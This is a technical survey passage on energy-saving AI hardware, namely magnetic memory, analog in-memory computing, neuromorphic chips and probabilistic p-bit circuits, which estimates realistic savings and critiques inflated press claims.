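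A team led by National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University in Taiwan solved this problem in 2025 with TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), Stanford University and others. They inserted thin layers of cobalt into the tungsten. Mertens (2025), *Researchers from TSMC, ITRI, Stanford and YMCT developed a 64-kilobit SOT-MRAM*, reports that the β-phase then survived 10 hours at 400°C and 30 minutes at 700°C. The team built a 64-kilobit array that switched in one nanosecond, with a TMR of 146% and projected data retention of more than ten years. Mertens gives no write energy, endurance or error rate.

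Tom's Hardware's *Next-gen MRAM breakthrough can flip bits at SRAM-rivalling speeds* contrasts the new memory's one-nanosecond switching with up to 10 nanoseconds for NYCU's earlier memory. ITRI and TSMC had already reported faster writing, at 0.4 nanoseconds, and an endurance of 7 trillion cycles, according to Converge Digest. The more important advance is a strong SOT material that survives ordinary chip manufacturing. The array is still tiny. It holds 64 kilobits, or 8 kilobytes, and the second-level cache of Nvidia's H100 is 6,400 times as large. NYCU's materials science department says the technology should benefit large language models if companies can commercialize it.

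In August 2026 the University of Texas at Austin announced results from SOT-MRAM that its engineers had made and tested with TSMC. The university's own article, *Could This Memory Tech Reduce AI’s Energy Demands?* (Levy, 2026), reports that each write takes 2 nanoseconds and 2 picojoules. *Evaluation of Wafer-Scale SOT-MRAM for Analog Crossbar Array Applications* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) appears to describe an earlier version of the work. It reports 350 femtojoules per write, about a sixth of the later figure, for devices taken from 4-kilobit arrays.

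The two energies probably belong to pulses of different lengths. Liu and colleagues measured the 350 femtojoules with 10-nanosecond pulses, which switch the devices at roughly 0.2 volts. A pulse of voltage V and duration t in a strip with resistance R uses

E = V²t/R.

A pulse one fifth as long uses 5.7 times the energy only if its voltage is 5.3 times higher, or about one volt. That roughly fits the "<1 V" that Liu and colleagues give for fast operation. If the fast writes do use that voltage, their table lists the best speed (2 nanoseconds) next to the best energy (350 femtojoules), although no single write achieves both.

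Almost all of this energy turns into heat in the metal strip. The barrier in Liu and colleagues' devices is 152 kT, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so a 350-femtojoule write uses more than 500,000 times the energy of the barrier and about 120 million times the Landauer limit. *Altermagnetic spintronics* (2025) points out that experimental magnetic bits have operated at the Landauer limit, but only with switching times longer than a microsecond. In principle, magnetic memory could therefore use far less energy, but nobody has shown how to achieve this at the speed of a processor.

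In earlier work on the same process, devices showed no degradation after more than 10¹² writes. At 10 nanoseconds per write, such a test takes about three hours, so engineers can run it directly. Liu and colleagues do not give the share of writes that fail. Their "write noise" of 0.1% is how much a device's resistance varies from one write to the next. The 2021 roadmap reports one failed write in a million for the best single devices. At that rate, loading the 500-gigabyte model from Epoch AI's example would leave four million wrong bits, so a large memory would need error correction or a check after each write.

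Differences between devices are a second source of errors. Across 100 devices, Liu and colleagues found that the conductance (the inverse of resistance) varied by about 10% in each state, with an average TMR of 166%. If the values follow a bell curve and all cells share one reference level for reading, the best reference lies about 4.5 standard deviations from each state's average, and roughly three cells in a million would be misread. A 4-kilobit array would usually have no such cells, but a cache as large as the H100's would have more than a thousand.

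For the AI tests, Liu and colleagues fed the measured device data into a simulator. In one test, the junctions stored the weights of a small network that recognizes handwritten digits and did the multiplications, an example of in-memory computing. The network reached 98.2% accuracy with ideal devices and 88% with the measured variation. Training it with artificial noise recovered up to 6%. Jean Anne Incorvia, who led the Texas project, told Levy that such chips could eventually replace conventional processors in devices such as sensors. She said a robot can connect to GPUs in a data center when it needs very high accuracy.

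### Comparison with SRAM and HBM

The table compares single cells of each memory type. *Electrical control of magnetism* provides all the figures except those in the second row, which come from *Spin-orbit torque switching*. The SRAM and DRAM figures in the 2023 estimates describe existing technology, and the MRAM figures are projections for optimized devices.

| Quantity | Dense SRAM | STT-MRAM | SOT-MRAM | DRAM |
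|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell area, 2023 estimate (µm²) | 0.0267 | 0.009–0.014 | 0.0282 | 0.0026 |
| Cell area, 2022 estimate (µm²) | 0.021 | 0.0081 | 0.0135 | – |
| Read time (ns) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 10 |
| Write time (ns) | 2.75 | 7.5 to over 10 | 1.2 | 10 |
| Read energy per bit (fJ) | 55 | 52–60 | 15 | 58 |
| Write energy per bit (fJ) | 76 | 375–500 | 75 | 89 |

An SOT-MRAM cell is 6% larger than an SRAM cell in the 2023 estimate and 36% smaller in the 2022 estimate, so it is unclear whether SOT-MRAM would save space. The Texas devices cannot show which estimate is right because they are much larger than the devices in either one. Each of their junctions is an ellipse of 75 by 230 nanometers and covers 0.0135 square micrometers, as much as the whole cell in the 2022 estimate. Some designs save space by placing several junctions on one write strip. With four junctions per strip, the 2022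 estimate falls to 0.009 square micrometers per bit, but reading takes about 10 nanoseconds.

The energy figures are just as uncertain. The 2023 projection gives SOT-MRAM about the same write energy as SRAM, but the Texas devices used 5 to 26 times as much. Levy's article compares them favorably with memories that need hundreds of picojoules, and Liu and colleagues compare them only with experimental or less common types, such as resistive and phase-change memory. Neither comparison includes SRAM, which SOT-MRAM would have to replace. ITRI and TSMC's earlier array supposedly used 1% of the power of STT-MRAM, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC tandem builds exotic new MRAM-based memory with radically lower latency*. That is a weak comparison, because STT-MRAM's writes use several times as much energy as SRAM's even in the projections.

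Even the smallest estimates in the table make MRAM cells much larger than HBM's DRAM cells, by about three times for STT and five times for a standard SOT cell. HBM also stacks its DRAM, so it needs even less area beside the processor. Using the smaller estimates, a model with a trillion four-bit weights would fill 84,000 square millimeters with SRAM cells, 54,000 with SOT cells or 32,000 with STT cells. The largest chips that manufacturers can print in one piece measure about 800 square millimeters, so the model would fill about 105 of them with SRAM, 68 with SOT or 41 with STT, leaving no room for arithmetic or for the circuits that read the memory.

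Memory on the processor chip can supply data faster than HBM. Each of the 72 chips in Epoch AI's example receives 8 terabytes per second from its HBM, or 64,000 bits per nanosecond. On-chip memory with a read time of one nanosecond could match this by reading 64,000 cells at once, and a large memory could read many more. On-chip SRAM has the same advantage, so the case for MRAM depends on fitting more bits into the same space.

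MRAM's cost per bit is hard to state because the memory exists mainly in test arrays, but cell area gives a rough idea. If a wafer cost the same with or without magnetic layers, SOT-MRAM would be at most 36% cheaper per bit than SRAM. The extra layers would reduce that advantage. SOT-MRAM needs at least five times as much area per bit as HBM, and it uses advanced logic wafers, which cost more than memory wafers. HBM's high price during the current shortage narrows the cost gap.

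### What magnetic memory could save

The cell figures allow a rough estimate of how replacing SRAM with SOT-MRAM would change the energy use of an AI chip that keeps its HBM. Reading a bit from HBM takes about 5,000 femtojoules. The table gives only 58 for a DRAM read, probably because it omits most of the energy needed to move the bit to the processor. If the chip then writes the bit into its own SRAM once and reads it once, the total is 5,000 + 76 + 55 = 5,131 femtojoules. With the projected SOT cell, the total would be 5,090, a saving of 0.8%. With the measured 350 femtojoules per write, it would instead rise by about 5%.

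The saving is larger when the chip reads each bit from SRAM many times, as in training or when it reads a prompt. With 100 reads per fetch, SRAM accounts for 53% of the memory energy, and the SOT cell would make that part 3.5 times cheaper. By Amdahl's law, the overall improvement is

1 / (0.47 + 0.53/3.5) = 1.6.

This would be a considerable saving in memory energy, but it leaves out the energy used by arithmetic and depends on a projected read energy that the sources disagree about. In contrast to that projection, *Spin-orbit torque switching* lists a higher read power for a dense SOT cell (about 33 nanowatts per bit) than for dense SRAM (7 nanowatts per bit).

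Magnetic memory would save little money. Ho and colleagues estimated that five years of electricity for an H100 costs about a tenth as much as the chip. Even if memory used all of that electricity, a 1.6-fold improvement in its energy efficiency would lower the combined cost of chip and power by only 3.4%. Smaller memory cells would also barely lower the purchase price. If SRAM covered half of each logic die and its area shrank by 36%, an AI chip's components would cost about 2% less, because logic dies account for only 13% of component cost.

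Designers could instead keep the cache's area the same and fit in more memory. At the 2022 density, a 78-megabyte SOT cache would fit in the area of a 50-megabyte SRAM cache. When the trillion-weight model is spread over 72 chips, it takes up 6.9 gigabytes per chip. The larger cache would hold 1.1% of that, compared with 0.7% before, so traffic from HBM during text generation would barely fall.

Fitting all the weights on the chip would save much more energy by eliminating the 5,000-femtojoule transfer from HBM. Small models can already fit. Fast writing is almost no use for storing weights, since they stay the same while the model runs. Dense STT cells would therefore be the better choice, and 10⁹ writes would be plenty. SOT-MRAM suits data that changes often, such as intermediate results, if its endurance proves sufficient.

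MRAM has a clearer advantage in devices that are mostly idle, because it keeps its contents without power and SRAM doesn't. The 2026 review *MRAM* describes TinyVers, a small machine-learning chip with 512 kilobytes of SRAM for work in progress and 512 kilobytes of MRAM for data that must be kept when the power is off. Such a chip can switch off between tasks without reloading its model. Operators of AI data centers would gain much less, because they try to keep their chips busy. They would also still have to pay for arithmetic, packaging, links between chips and, for large models, HBM.

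### Claims of 100-fold and tenfold savings

In September 2026, TechRadar's *Scientists develop ‘ultrafast magnetic-field pulses’ memory system* said in its headline that a new method could cut the energy use of AI data centers 100-fold. The University of Edinburgh research behind it concerns the energy needed to write a magnetic bit. ELEKTRONIKPRAXIS's *Studie stellt Speicher mit „bis zu 99 Prozent geringerem Energiebedarf“ in Aussicht* (2026) describes the claim more narrowly, as a theoretical reduction in write energy of about 100-fold compared with existing technology.

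The Edinburgh physicists used optimal control theory, a branch of mathematics for finding the most efficient way to move a system from one state to another, to calculate the shape of a magnetic pulse that steers the magnet instead of overpowering it. InternetUA's *Науковці розробили метод запису даних у пам’ять* (2026) reports that they simulated three magnetic materials, each a single layer thick, and did not build a memory device. In the simulations, the magnets switched in 1 to 10 picoseconds and used 0.94 to 9.7 nanojoules, compared with 42.8 to 91.2 nanojoules for ordinary magnetic pulses. The saving is 46-fold at the low ends of the two energy ranges and 9-fold at the high ends.

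Even the lowest of these energies is about 2,700 times what Liu and colleagues measured for a current-driven SOT write, and about 300 billion times the Landauer limit. The physicists calculate that smaller devices and better materials could bring the energy down to femtojoules, which might be less than either STT or SOT needs. That would be a real advance for magnetic memory, but it could not cut a data center's energy use 100-fold, because cutting write energy 100-fold has that effect only if writes use all the energy. In the example with one SRAM write and one read per bit fetched from HBM, writing to SRAM takes 1.5% of the memory energy. Manufacturers would also first have to replace the working memory of current AI chips, which isn't magnetic.

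*熵旋芯智雷坤：MRAM存算一体芯片可使AI推理Token成本降低约10倍* (2026), a brief report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社, describes an investor presentation by Lei Kun, founder of the start-up 熵旋芯智. He said that chips which compute inside MRAM use nearly ten times less energy than SRAM and could therefore make AI inference about ten times cheaper per token. His company had completed two funding rounds and was close to finishing a third. The report names no model, workload or measured chip.

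Electricity is a small part of the cost of producing tokens, so a chip with the H100's price and speed but a tenth of its energy use would make them only about 8% cheaper. To make them ten times cheaper, the start-up's chip would also have to produce about ten times as many tokens per dollar of purchase price. Computing inside the memory might raise output because the chip would not have to wait for weights to arrive, but Lei's comparison is with SRAM, while most providers run large models from HBM.

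## Chips that compute inside memory or imitate neurons

An in-memory computing chip multiplies inside the memory cells that hold a model's weights, so it doesn't have to fetch them first. Most designs use analog signals, in which the size of a voltage or current represents a number. Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's neurons, which stay inactive until a signal arrives. Both kinds of chip have saved energy in small tests, usually with one input at a time. Data centers run large models for many users at once, which removes much of this saving.

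### How a grid of cells multiplies

A crossbar array is a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a memory cell at each crossing. Each cell stores a weight as its conductance G. The chip applies the input numbers as voltages, one per row. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is its conductance times the voltage. The currents in a column flow into the same wire and add up, so column j delivers

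I_j = G_1j V_1 + G_2j V_2 + …

The table shows a grid with two rows and two columns. Conductances are in microsiemens (µS), and a cell of 1 µS passes one microampere (µA) per volt.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, input 0.1 V | 20 µS gives 2 µA | 5 µS gives 0.5 µA |
| Row 2, input 0.2 V | 10 µS gives 2 µA | 30 µS gives 6 µA |
| Sum | 4 µA | 6.5 µA |

The grid has done four multiplications and two additions in one step. A grid with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns would do a million multiplications in one step. Conductance can't be negative, so designers often use two cells per weight and subtract one current from the other.

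The rest of the chip is usually digital, so each row needs a converter that turns a number into a voltage, and each column needs one that turns the current back into a number. According to Kurebayashi and colleagues, these conversions become the next bottleneck in energy and chip area when a network returns to digital form after every layer. Larger arrays need fewer converters per cell, because the number of cells grows with the square of the number of converters. But voltage drops along a wire, so cells far from the input receive less voltage than they should. For this reason, Leroux, Manea and colleagues limited their arrays to 64 by 64 cells in *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models* (2024).

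Analog cells also store weights inexactly. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, describe the error with a simple model. A cell meant to hold the weight w actually holds

w(1 + σZ),

where Z is a random number from a bell curve and σ is the typical relative error. One might expect such errors to cancel in a long sum. They partly do, but if the products have mixed signs, the products cancel too. Both the sum and its error then grow with the square root of the number of cells, and the relative error stays near σ however large the array is. In many cells the conductance also drifts after writing, which adds to the error over time.

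Writing is also slow. Leroux and colleagues consider memory cells that keep their contents without power unsuitable for the KV cache, which changes with every token, because the cells take too long and use too much energy to write, and wear out too quickly. Training would be harder still, because it changes every weight at every step. IBM's *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing using low-rank adapters* offers a partial solution by writing the analog weights once and adapting the model to new tasks through small external modules.

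### Savings for one user and for many

The figures from earlier sections give a rough estimate of how much energy a chip saves by not fetching weights. Reading a 4-bit weight from HBM takes about 20,000 femtojoules. The two operations that use the weight for one token take about 360 femtojoules on an H100, if halving the precision doubles the chip's efficiency. A chip that generates text for a single user therefore uses 98% of this energy to fetch weights, and it would use 57 times less if the weights never moved.

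With 300 users in a batch, each fetched weight is used for 300 tokens, so the fetch takes only 67 femtojoules per token. Eliminating the fetch would reduce energy use by 16%, or a factor of 1.2. Saving much more would require analog multiplication to use far less energy than digital multiplication. The same applies to training, where each fetched weight is used for thousands of tokens.

In-memory computing could also give much faster answers when a rack serves only a few users. But in Epoch AI's example, arithmetic and memory traffic take equal time at about 870 users, and removing the traffic alone would no longer help at that point.

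Most in-memory and neuromorphic projects aim at devices such as phones, sensors and robots. These devices have limited batteries, run small models that might fit on one chip, and usually handle one input at a time.

### Magnetic and resistive arrays

Kurebayashi and colleagues describe two working arrays of magnetic tunnel junctions on ordinary CMOS chips, one with 4,096 junctions and the other with 20,000. The smaller array reached 405 trillion operations per second per watt, or 4.05 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. That is nearly 300 times the H100's figure for 16-bit numbers, but each junction stores only one bit. If the array's inputs are also single bits, the fair comparison is with one-bit arithmetic on the H100. Epoch AI's rule of thumb for number formats would put the H100 at 2.2 × 10¹³ one-bit operations per joule, about one-eighteenth of the array's figure. By the square rule for multiplier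 circuits, the H100 would reach 3.6 × 10¹⁴, nearly matching the array.

A trillion one-bit weights would fill about 244 million arrays of 4,096 cells, or 50 million of the larger ones. At the density of the smallest STT cells in the previous section, a trillion junctions would cover only about 8,100 square millimeters, about the area of ten of the largest chips. The surrounding circuits are the harder part. If each small array has 64 columns, there are 15.6 billion outputs to read, and designers would also need a network to carry the results from one array to the next.

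Resistive memory is further along. Its cells, also called memristors, change resistance under a strong enough voltage and keep the new value afterwards. Each cell can be set to many intermediate resistances, so it can hold several bits.

In July 2026 the memory maker SK hynix, the start-up TetraMem and the University of Southern California presented a memristor chip for small devices, made with an old 65-nanometer process. 快科技's *65nm做AI芯片能效远超A100！SK海力士这次玩大了* (2026) reports an efficiency of 21.3 trillion operations per joule. If these are 8-bit operations, the chip is 7.6 times as efficient as the H100. Shilov's *SK hynix and TetraMem collaborate on experimental chip to bolster energy efficiency* (2026) describes it as a proof of concept with a theoretical peak of 2.54 trillion operations per second. At that peak, about 770 of these chips would match the speed of one H100.

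The chip is also built for a different task from running language models. 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스, HBM 이후 '메모리 연산' 기술 검증*, presents it as a technology that could follow HBM, but the research paper is about depthwise convolution, which filters each channel of an image separately and is common in lightweight image-recognition networks. Language models rely on much larger matrices.

TetraMem's own products are closer to running language models. In May 2026 the company announced that its MLX200, a resistive-memory chip made with TSMC's 22-nanometer process, had passed initial tests, and promised evaluation kits for the second half of the year. In October it finished designing a successor, the MLX300. *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the MLX300 will hold up to 64 million 4-bit weights and should reach 50 to 80 trillion operations per joule on audio, vision and small language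 models.

These are targets for a chip that TetraMem had just sent to manufacturing. If it meets them, it will be 9 to 14 times as efficient as an H100 doing 4-bit arithmetic at full speed. Ordinary chips improving by 40% a year from 2022 would catch up around 2029 or 2030. Capacity is a bigger limit, because a model with one billion weights would need 16 of these chips, and the trillion-weight model from Epoch AI's example would need more than 15,000.

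### Language models on noisy cells

An ordinary language model loses accuracy on analog hardware because it wasn't trained to tolerate small errors in its weights. In *Analog Foundation Models* (2025), Büchel, Chalas and colleagues at IBM retrained two small models, Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B, to tolerate noise and low-precision inputs and outputs. Under simulated analog noise, the retrained models performed about as well as digital versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs. They were also easier to run on low-precision digital chips, so the method benefits conventional hardware too.

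Results for larger models are less encouraging. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) simulates fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights and 32 blocks of layers. Only the attention weights in the first six blocks are analog. With 7-bit input converters and slight input noise, the question-answering score fell from 48.5 to 31.5 with one training method and from 48.4 to 43.9 with another.

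Feng and colleagues tested models of this size on a cluster of 16 analog chips that store weights in flash memory. The chips did only the large matrix multiplications, and ordinary digital computers did everything else. The typical weight error was 15%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B's accuracy dropped from 74.8% to 51.2%. Feng and colleagues estimate that the model could tolerate a weight error of only about 3% before its score fell noticeably.

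One reason for the large drop is that a standard language model can't revise a token once it has written it. If noise makes it write "wine" instead of "water", every later token builds on the mistake. Diffusion language models instead start with masked text and fill it in over many rounds, beginning with the tokens they predict with the most confidence. LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model about the same size as Llama, fell only from 70.2% to 62.8% on the same hardware, although it was trained on much less text.

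Feng and colleagues tested whether the many rounds simply average out the noise. If so, drawing new random errors in every round should help, but they found no consistent improvement. They also forced small diffusion models to fix a token either immediately or eight rounds later. In the smaller of two models, the share of later tokens that came out differently fell from 83.5% to 26.5% with the delay. Waiting for more context therefore seems to be at least part of the reason.

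The extra rounds take time and energy. On the analog chips, LLaDA used 0.41 joules per answer with 64 rounds and got 22.7% of the problems right. With 512 rounds it used 3.15 joules and got 71.2%, close to its digital score of 74.1%. An analog chip would need a large energy advantage per operation to make up for eight times as many rounds. Feng and colleagues compare the two kinds of model on the same hardware, but they do not compare the cluster's energy use with a GPU's.

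### Attention with charge-based cells

Leroux and colleagues designed an analog circuit for attention, the step in which a model relates each new token to the earlier ones. The circuit's memory cells must be quick to write because they hold the KV cache, which changes with every new token. The researchers chose gain cells, which store a number as the charge on a capacitor. A separate transistor turns the capacitor's voltage into a current, so reading does not drain the charge. They published the design in a journal in 2025, but the figures below come from the 2024 preprint.

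For each attention head (one of several attention units that work in parallel), one set of arrays holds the keys, which describe what each earlier token is about, and a second set holds the values, the information to pass on. The new token's query enters the first set as voltage pulses of different lengths, and the resulting currents measure how relevant each earlier token is. Other circuits turn these currents directly into pulses for the second set, so the design needs no analog-to-digital converter between the two. The design must replace softmax, the usual function for weighting tokens, with a simpler one.

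The circuit exists only in simulation, where it takes 65 nanoseconds and 6.1 nanojoules to process each token in each attention head. Leroux and colleagues compare these figures with measurements on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer GPU. For attention alone, their circuit would be 300 times faster than the GPU and use 90,000 times less energy. A simulated language model the size of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, did about as well as GPT-2 on most tests but was worse at predicting the last word of a passage.

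The factor of 90,000 is partly due to how inefficiently a GPU runs such a small job. It implies that the RTX 4090 spent about 6.6 millijoules per token on twelve attention heads with up to 1,024 earlier tokens each. Fetching all their keys and values from HBM at 16 bits would take about 0.13 millijoules, and the arithmetic would add very little. A fully used data-center chip might therefore need 50 times less energy than the RTX 4090 did, reducing the analog circuit's advantage to a factor of about 1,700. Two thirds of the circuit's energy goes to digital control, so better analog cells alone would not reduce its energy use much.

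Leakage could be a serious problem. In standard silicon, the stored voltage decays with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. At 65 nanoseconds per layer, the voltage stored for the oldest of 1,024 tokens would fall by only about 15%. But the rest of the model also takes time. The rack in Epoch AI's example takes 0.87 milliseconds per token, and at that speed the cells would lose nearly all their charge after a few dozen tokens. Leroux and colleagues point to cells made with oxide transistors, which hold their charge about a thousand times longer. At the rack's speed, those would lose about 16% over 1,024 tokens.

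Each conversation also needs its own cells. Leroux and colleagues estimate 0.5 square millimeters per attention head, which comes to 72 square millimeters for GPT-2's 144 heads. Without stacking, the largest chip could hold 11 conversations of 1,024 tokens.

Faster attention would save little time on short conversations. In Epoch AI's example with 100 users and prompts of 8,000 tokens, the KV cache accounts for only 50 of the 918 milliseconds of decoding, so eliminating that time would make decoding 6% faster. The time grows with the length of the conversation. At 80,000 tokens it would be roughly a third of the total, and eliminating it would speed up decoding about 1.5-fold.

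### SpiNNaker2 and its energy savings

SpiNNaker2, a neuromorphic chip from Dresden and Manchester, uses ordinary digital circuits made in a 22-nanometer process. Each of its 152 small processors simulates a group of neurons and sends a short message only when one of them fires. When little is happening, the whole chip draws less than 250 milliwatts.

Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026), in *The SpiNNaker2 chip*, trained a small network of such neurons to recognize spoken keywords and compared the chip with an Nvidia V100, a GPU several generations old. SpiNNaker2 used 52 kilojoules, about an eighth of the V100's 419, but took 500 hours, compared with about two hours for the V100.

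Training used only 12 of the chip's 152 processors, so Scholze and colleagues counted all the extra power it required but only 7.9% of the chip's baseline power. They adjusted the V100's figure in the same way, for 27% utilization. The last row of the table uses their measurements to count the full power of each chip.

| | Nvidia V100 | SpiNNaker2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 1 h 58 min | 500 h |
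| Inputs processed at once | 100 | 1 |
| Energy, counting part of the baseline power | 419 kJ | 52 kJ |
| Energy, counting all of it | 646 kJ | 525 kJ |

The eightfold saving shrinks to 1.2-fold if the unused processors are included. Leaving them out would be fair if other work could keep them busy. Scholze and colleagues streamed the training data from a host computer. They expect much faster training if the chip instead reads the data from attached DRAM and processes several inputs in parallel. If the work divided perfectly, about 20 fully used chips would match the V100's speed.

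Other tests on the chip show how much the number of inputs affects its energy use compared with a GPU's. For a small layer that multiplies a few lists of numbers by a matrix, SpiNNaker2 used 0.06 millijoules and Nvidia's A100 used 1.3. Nvidia's software could not process fewer than 17 lists at once, so the A100 probably did more work than necessary. For a large layer with 512 lists, SpiNNaker2 used four times as much energy as the A100 and took 700 times as long. It spent most of that time moving data to and from its external memory.

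The best result came from a small language model whose neurons send a message only when their value crosses a threshold, which cuts communication. SpiNNaker2 used 65 millijoules per inference, about one-eighteenth of the 1.19 joules used by an A100. But it took eight times as long, and the test again used one input at a time.

SpiNNaker2 does arithmetic about as efficiently as an H100, at up to 2.8 trillion 8-bit operations per joule. It saves energy by skipping work and using little power when idle. A system in Dresden combines 35,000 chips in eight racks, and its developers are still writing the software to use it at full scale. The chips have almost 700 gigabytes of on-chip memory in total, enough to hold the trillion-weight model at 4 bits per weight. But their combined peak speed at 8 bits equals that of only about 80 H100s.

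### Magnetic neurons and synapses

SpiNNaker2 uses software and thousands of transistors to imitate a neuron. Some physicists hope a single magnetic device can do the same job. In *Spintronic Neuromorphic Hardware Using Domain Wall-Based Neurons and Quantized Synapses* (May 2026), Bandekar, Ganguly and colleagues simulated magnetic strips, each with two regions magnetized in opposite directions. A current pushes the boundary between the regions, called a domain wall, along the strip. The wall's position determines the strip's conductance, so the strip can act as a neuron whose output grows with its input.

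A second kind of strip acts as a synapse, the connection that holds a weight. It has five or ten pairs of notches that catch the wall, and each pair gives the strip a different conductance. A simulated network with full-precision weights recognized 97% of handwritten digits and 86% of clothing images. When Bandekar and colleagues rounded the weights to the available conductance levels, accuracy fell to 95% and 62%. Further training brought both scores nearly back to their original values.

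Even with ten notches, a synapse stores only about three bits. It measures 1,500 by 150 nanometers, about 28 times the area of the smallest STT cell in the previous section. A large model would therefore need much more chip area with these synapses than with ordinary magnetic memory. Bandekar and colleagues intend the synapses for small devices. They train the weights on conventional computers because repeatedly rewriting the magnets would be slow and use a lot of energy.

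An artificial neuron designed at Oakland University in Michigan joins a magnetic tunnel junction to an ordinary transistor to produce short voltage spikes. Wojciechowska (2026) reported in November that the neuron responds in under 5 nanoseconds (*Magnetyczne złącza tunelowe zamiast cyfrowych tranzystorów. Nowa architektura sztucznych neuronów*). In simulation, a small network of these neurons learned XOR, a logic function with only four possible inputs. The engineers have not yet built a prototype. Wojciechowska suggests that the work could lead to AI chips that are 500 times more energy-efficient, but that number did not come from the simulation and matches her estimate of how much more energy data centers use than a human brain on comparable tasks.

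Kurebayashi and colleagues describe a physical magnetic network that identified drones from their radio signals with over 99% accuracy. Its magnetic devices work directly with radio waves, so it needs no analog-to-digital converters. Its developers estimate that a version with 20-nanometer junctions would use 10 femtojoules per synaptic operation, about 36 times less than the H100 uses for a 4-bit multiplication and addition. At the efficiency limit Ho and colleagues give for CMOS, the same multiplication and addition would take even less energy, about 0.4 femtojoules.

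### Proposals for larger systems

*Material to system-level benchmarking of CMOS-integrated RRAM with ultra-fast switching* (2023) cites predictions that analog in-memory chips could train networks 100 to 1,000 times more efficiently than GPUs. Nearly all of that gain would have to come from more efficient arithmetic, because training already uses each fetched weight for many examples, which keeps the overhead of fetching small. The memory cells would also have to withstand constant rewriting as the weights change.

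One proposal for inference is to use mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many blocks, called experts. Users who need different experts can't share a fetch of weights from memory. If 300 users share a chip and each expert handles one token in 20, each fetch of an expert's weights serves only 15 tokens. Eliminating the fetches would then cut energy use 4.7-fold, compared with 1.2-fold if all 300 users shared each fetch. But the arrays must hold all the experts, even though most are idle at any moment. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) notes that earlier analog studies of language models stopped at 1 to 3 billion weights, well below the usual size of such models.

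The software and system design also need work. *Memory Is All You Need* (2024) finds that most research on in-memory computing focuses on individual circuits, and says wider use depends partly on ease of programming and better benchmarks. IBM's *Analog in-memory computing for large language model inference: opportunities and challenges* proposes using analog arrays only for the operations that suit them, alongside other kinds of hardware in the same system.

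SK hynix is also pursuing a more conventional approach that avoids analog noise by adding arithmetic circuits to DRAM instead of computing with the memory cells themselves. 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스, '연산하는 메모리'로 AI 병목 푼다…"S램보다 용량 300배"*, reports that the company showed chips, accelerator cards and a working server at a conference in September 2026, and plans to extend the system to whole racks. Arithmetic circuits take up space needed for storage, so SK hynix wants to make them on separate chips and bond those chips directly to the memory.

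A vice president of the company said such memory could store about 300 times as much data as SRAM in the same area. The cell sizes in the previous section explain only a factor of 8 to 10. The rest would have to come from stacking many layers of memory, or from comparing complete products instead of cells.

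## Chips that compute with random bits

Noise lowers the accuracy of analog in-memory chips, but probabilistic chips use it to compute. They are built from p-bits (probabilistic bits), circuits that flip at random between 0 and 1 with a probability that their inputs control. Networks of p-bits can generate images. In 2025, the start-up Extropic estimated that they could generate tiny black-and-white pictures with about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU. Large language models work very differently, and developers would have to redesign them to get a similar energy saving.

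### How linked p-bits draw samples

Each p-bit multiplies the current values of its neighbors by weights, adds the results, and adds a constant called the bias. For p-bit number i, this gives

I_i = b_i + w_i1 x_1 + w_i2 x_2 + …

The p-bit then takes the value 1 with probability

P(x_i = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−I_i)).

This function is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. An input of 0 gives a probability of 50%, an input of 1 gives 73%, and an input of −1 gives 27%.

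Together, these rules make some combinations of values more common than others. Each combination has a score called its energy, which has nothing to do with electricity. For two p-bits, the energy is

E = −(w x_1 x_2 + b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2),

and a larger network has one such term for every link and every p-bit. The probability of a combination is proportional to exp(−E), so low-energy combinations are the most common. A model that defines probabilities in this way is an energy-based model, and the version with linked binary variables is a Boltzmann machine. The table shows two p-bits with a link of w = 2 and biases of −1.

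| x_1 | x_2 | Energy | exp(−E) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 36.6% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 13.4% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.37 | 13.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 36.6% |

For 100 p-bits, the table would have 2¹⁰⁰ rows, too many for any computer to write out. A chip can still draw samples by updating one p-bit at a time based on the current values of the others, a procedure called Gibbs sampling. In the example, p-bit 2 has the value 1 in half of the samples. When it does, p-bit 1 has an input of 2 − 1 = 1 and becomes 1 with a probability of 73.1%, so both are 1 in 36.6% of samples, as in the table. P-bits that aren't linked to each other can update at the same time, so a large chip can update half of its p-bits at once.

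Training adjusts the weights until combinations that resemble the data have low energy. But a model that fits its data closely can be very slow to sample. If the link is 20 and the biases are −10, the two p-bits have the same value 99.995% of the time. To get from 00 to 11, one of them has to flip first, which has a 1 in 22,000 chance of happening per update. A model trained on pictures of clothing is slow to move from shoes to shirts for the same reason.

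### Where the randomness comes from

A magnetic tunnel junction that is too unstable to serve as memory can supply random bits. Memory cells need an energy barrier of at least about 40 kT. With a barrier of 5 kT, a junction flips about every 150 nanoseconds on average, and a small current or voltage makes one state more likely than the other. It is hard to make junctions that flip at the same rate, because a barrier of 6 kT instead of 5 kT slows the flipping 2.7-fold.

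Ordinary transistors can also supply the noise. At very low voltages, so few electrons flow that their random arrival noticeably disturbs the current. Extropic's circuit compares this noisy signal with a threshold and outputs 0 or 1, and a control voltage shifts the odds. *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of the circuit on a test chip. The probability of a 1 closely follows a sigmoid as the control voltage changes. The circuit produces a fresh bit about every 100 nanoseconds and uses about 0.35 femtojoules per bit, roughly 2,000 times less than an H100 uses for one 16-bit operation.

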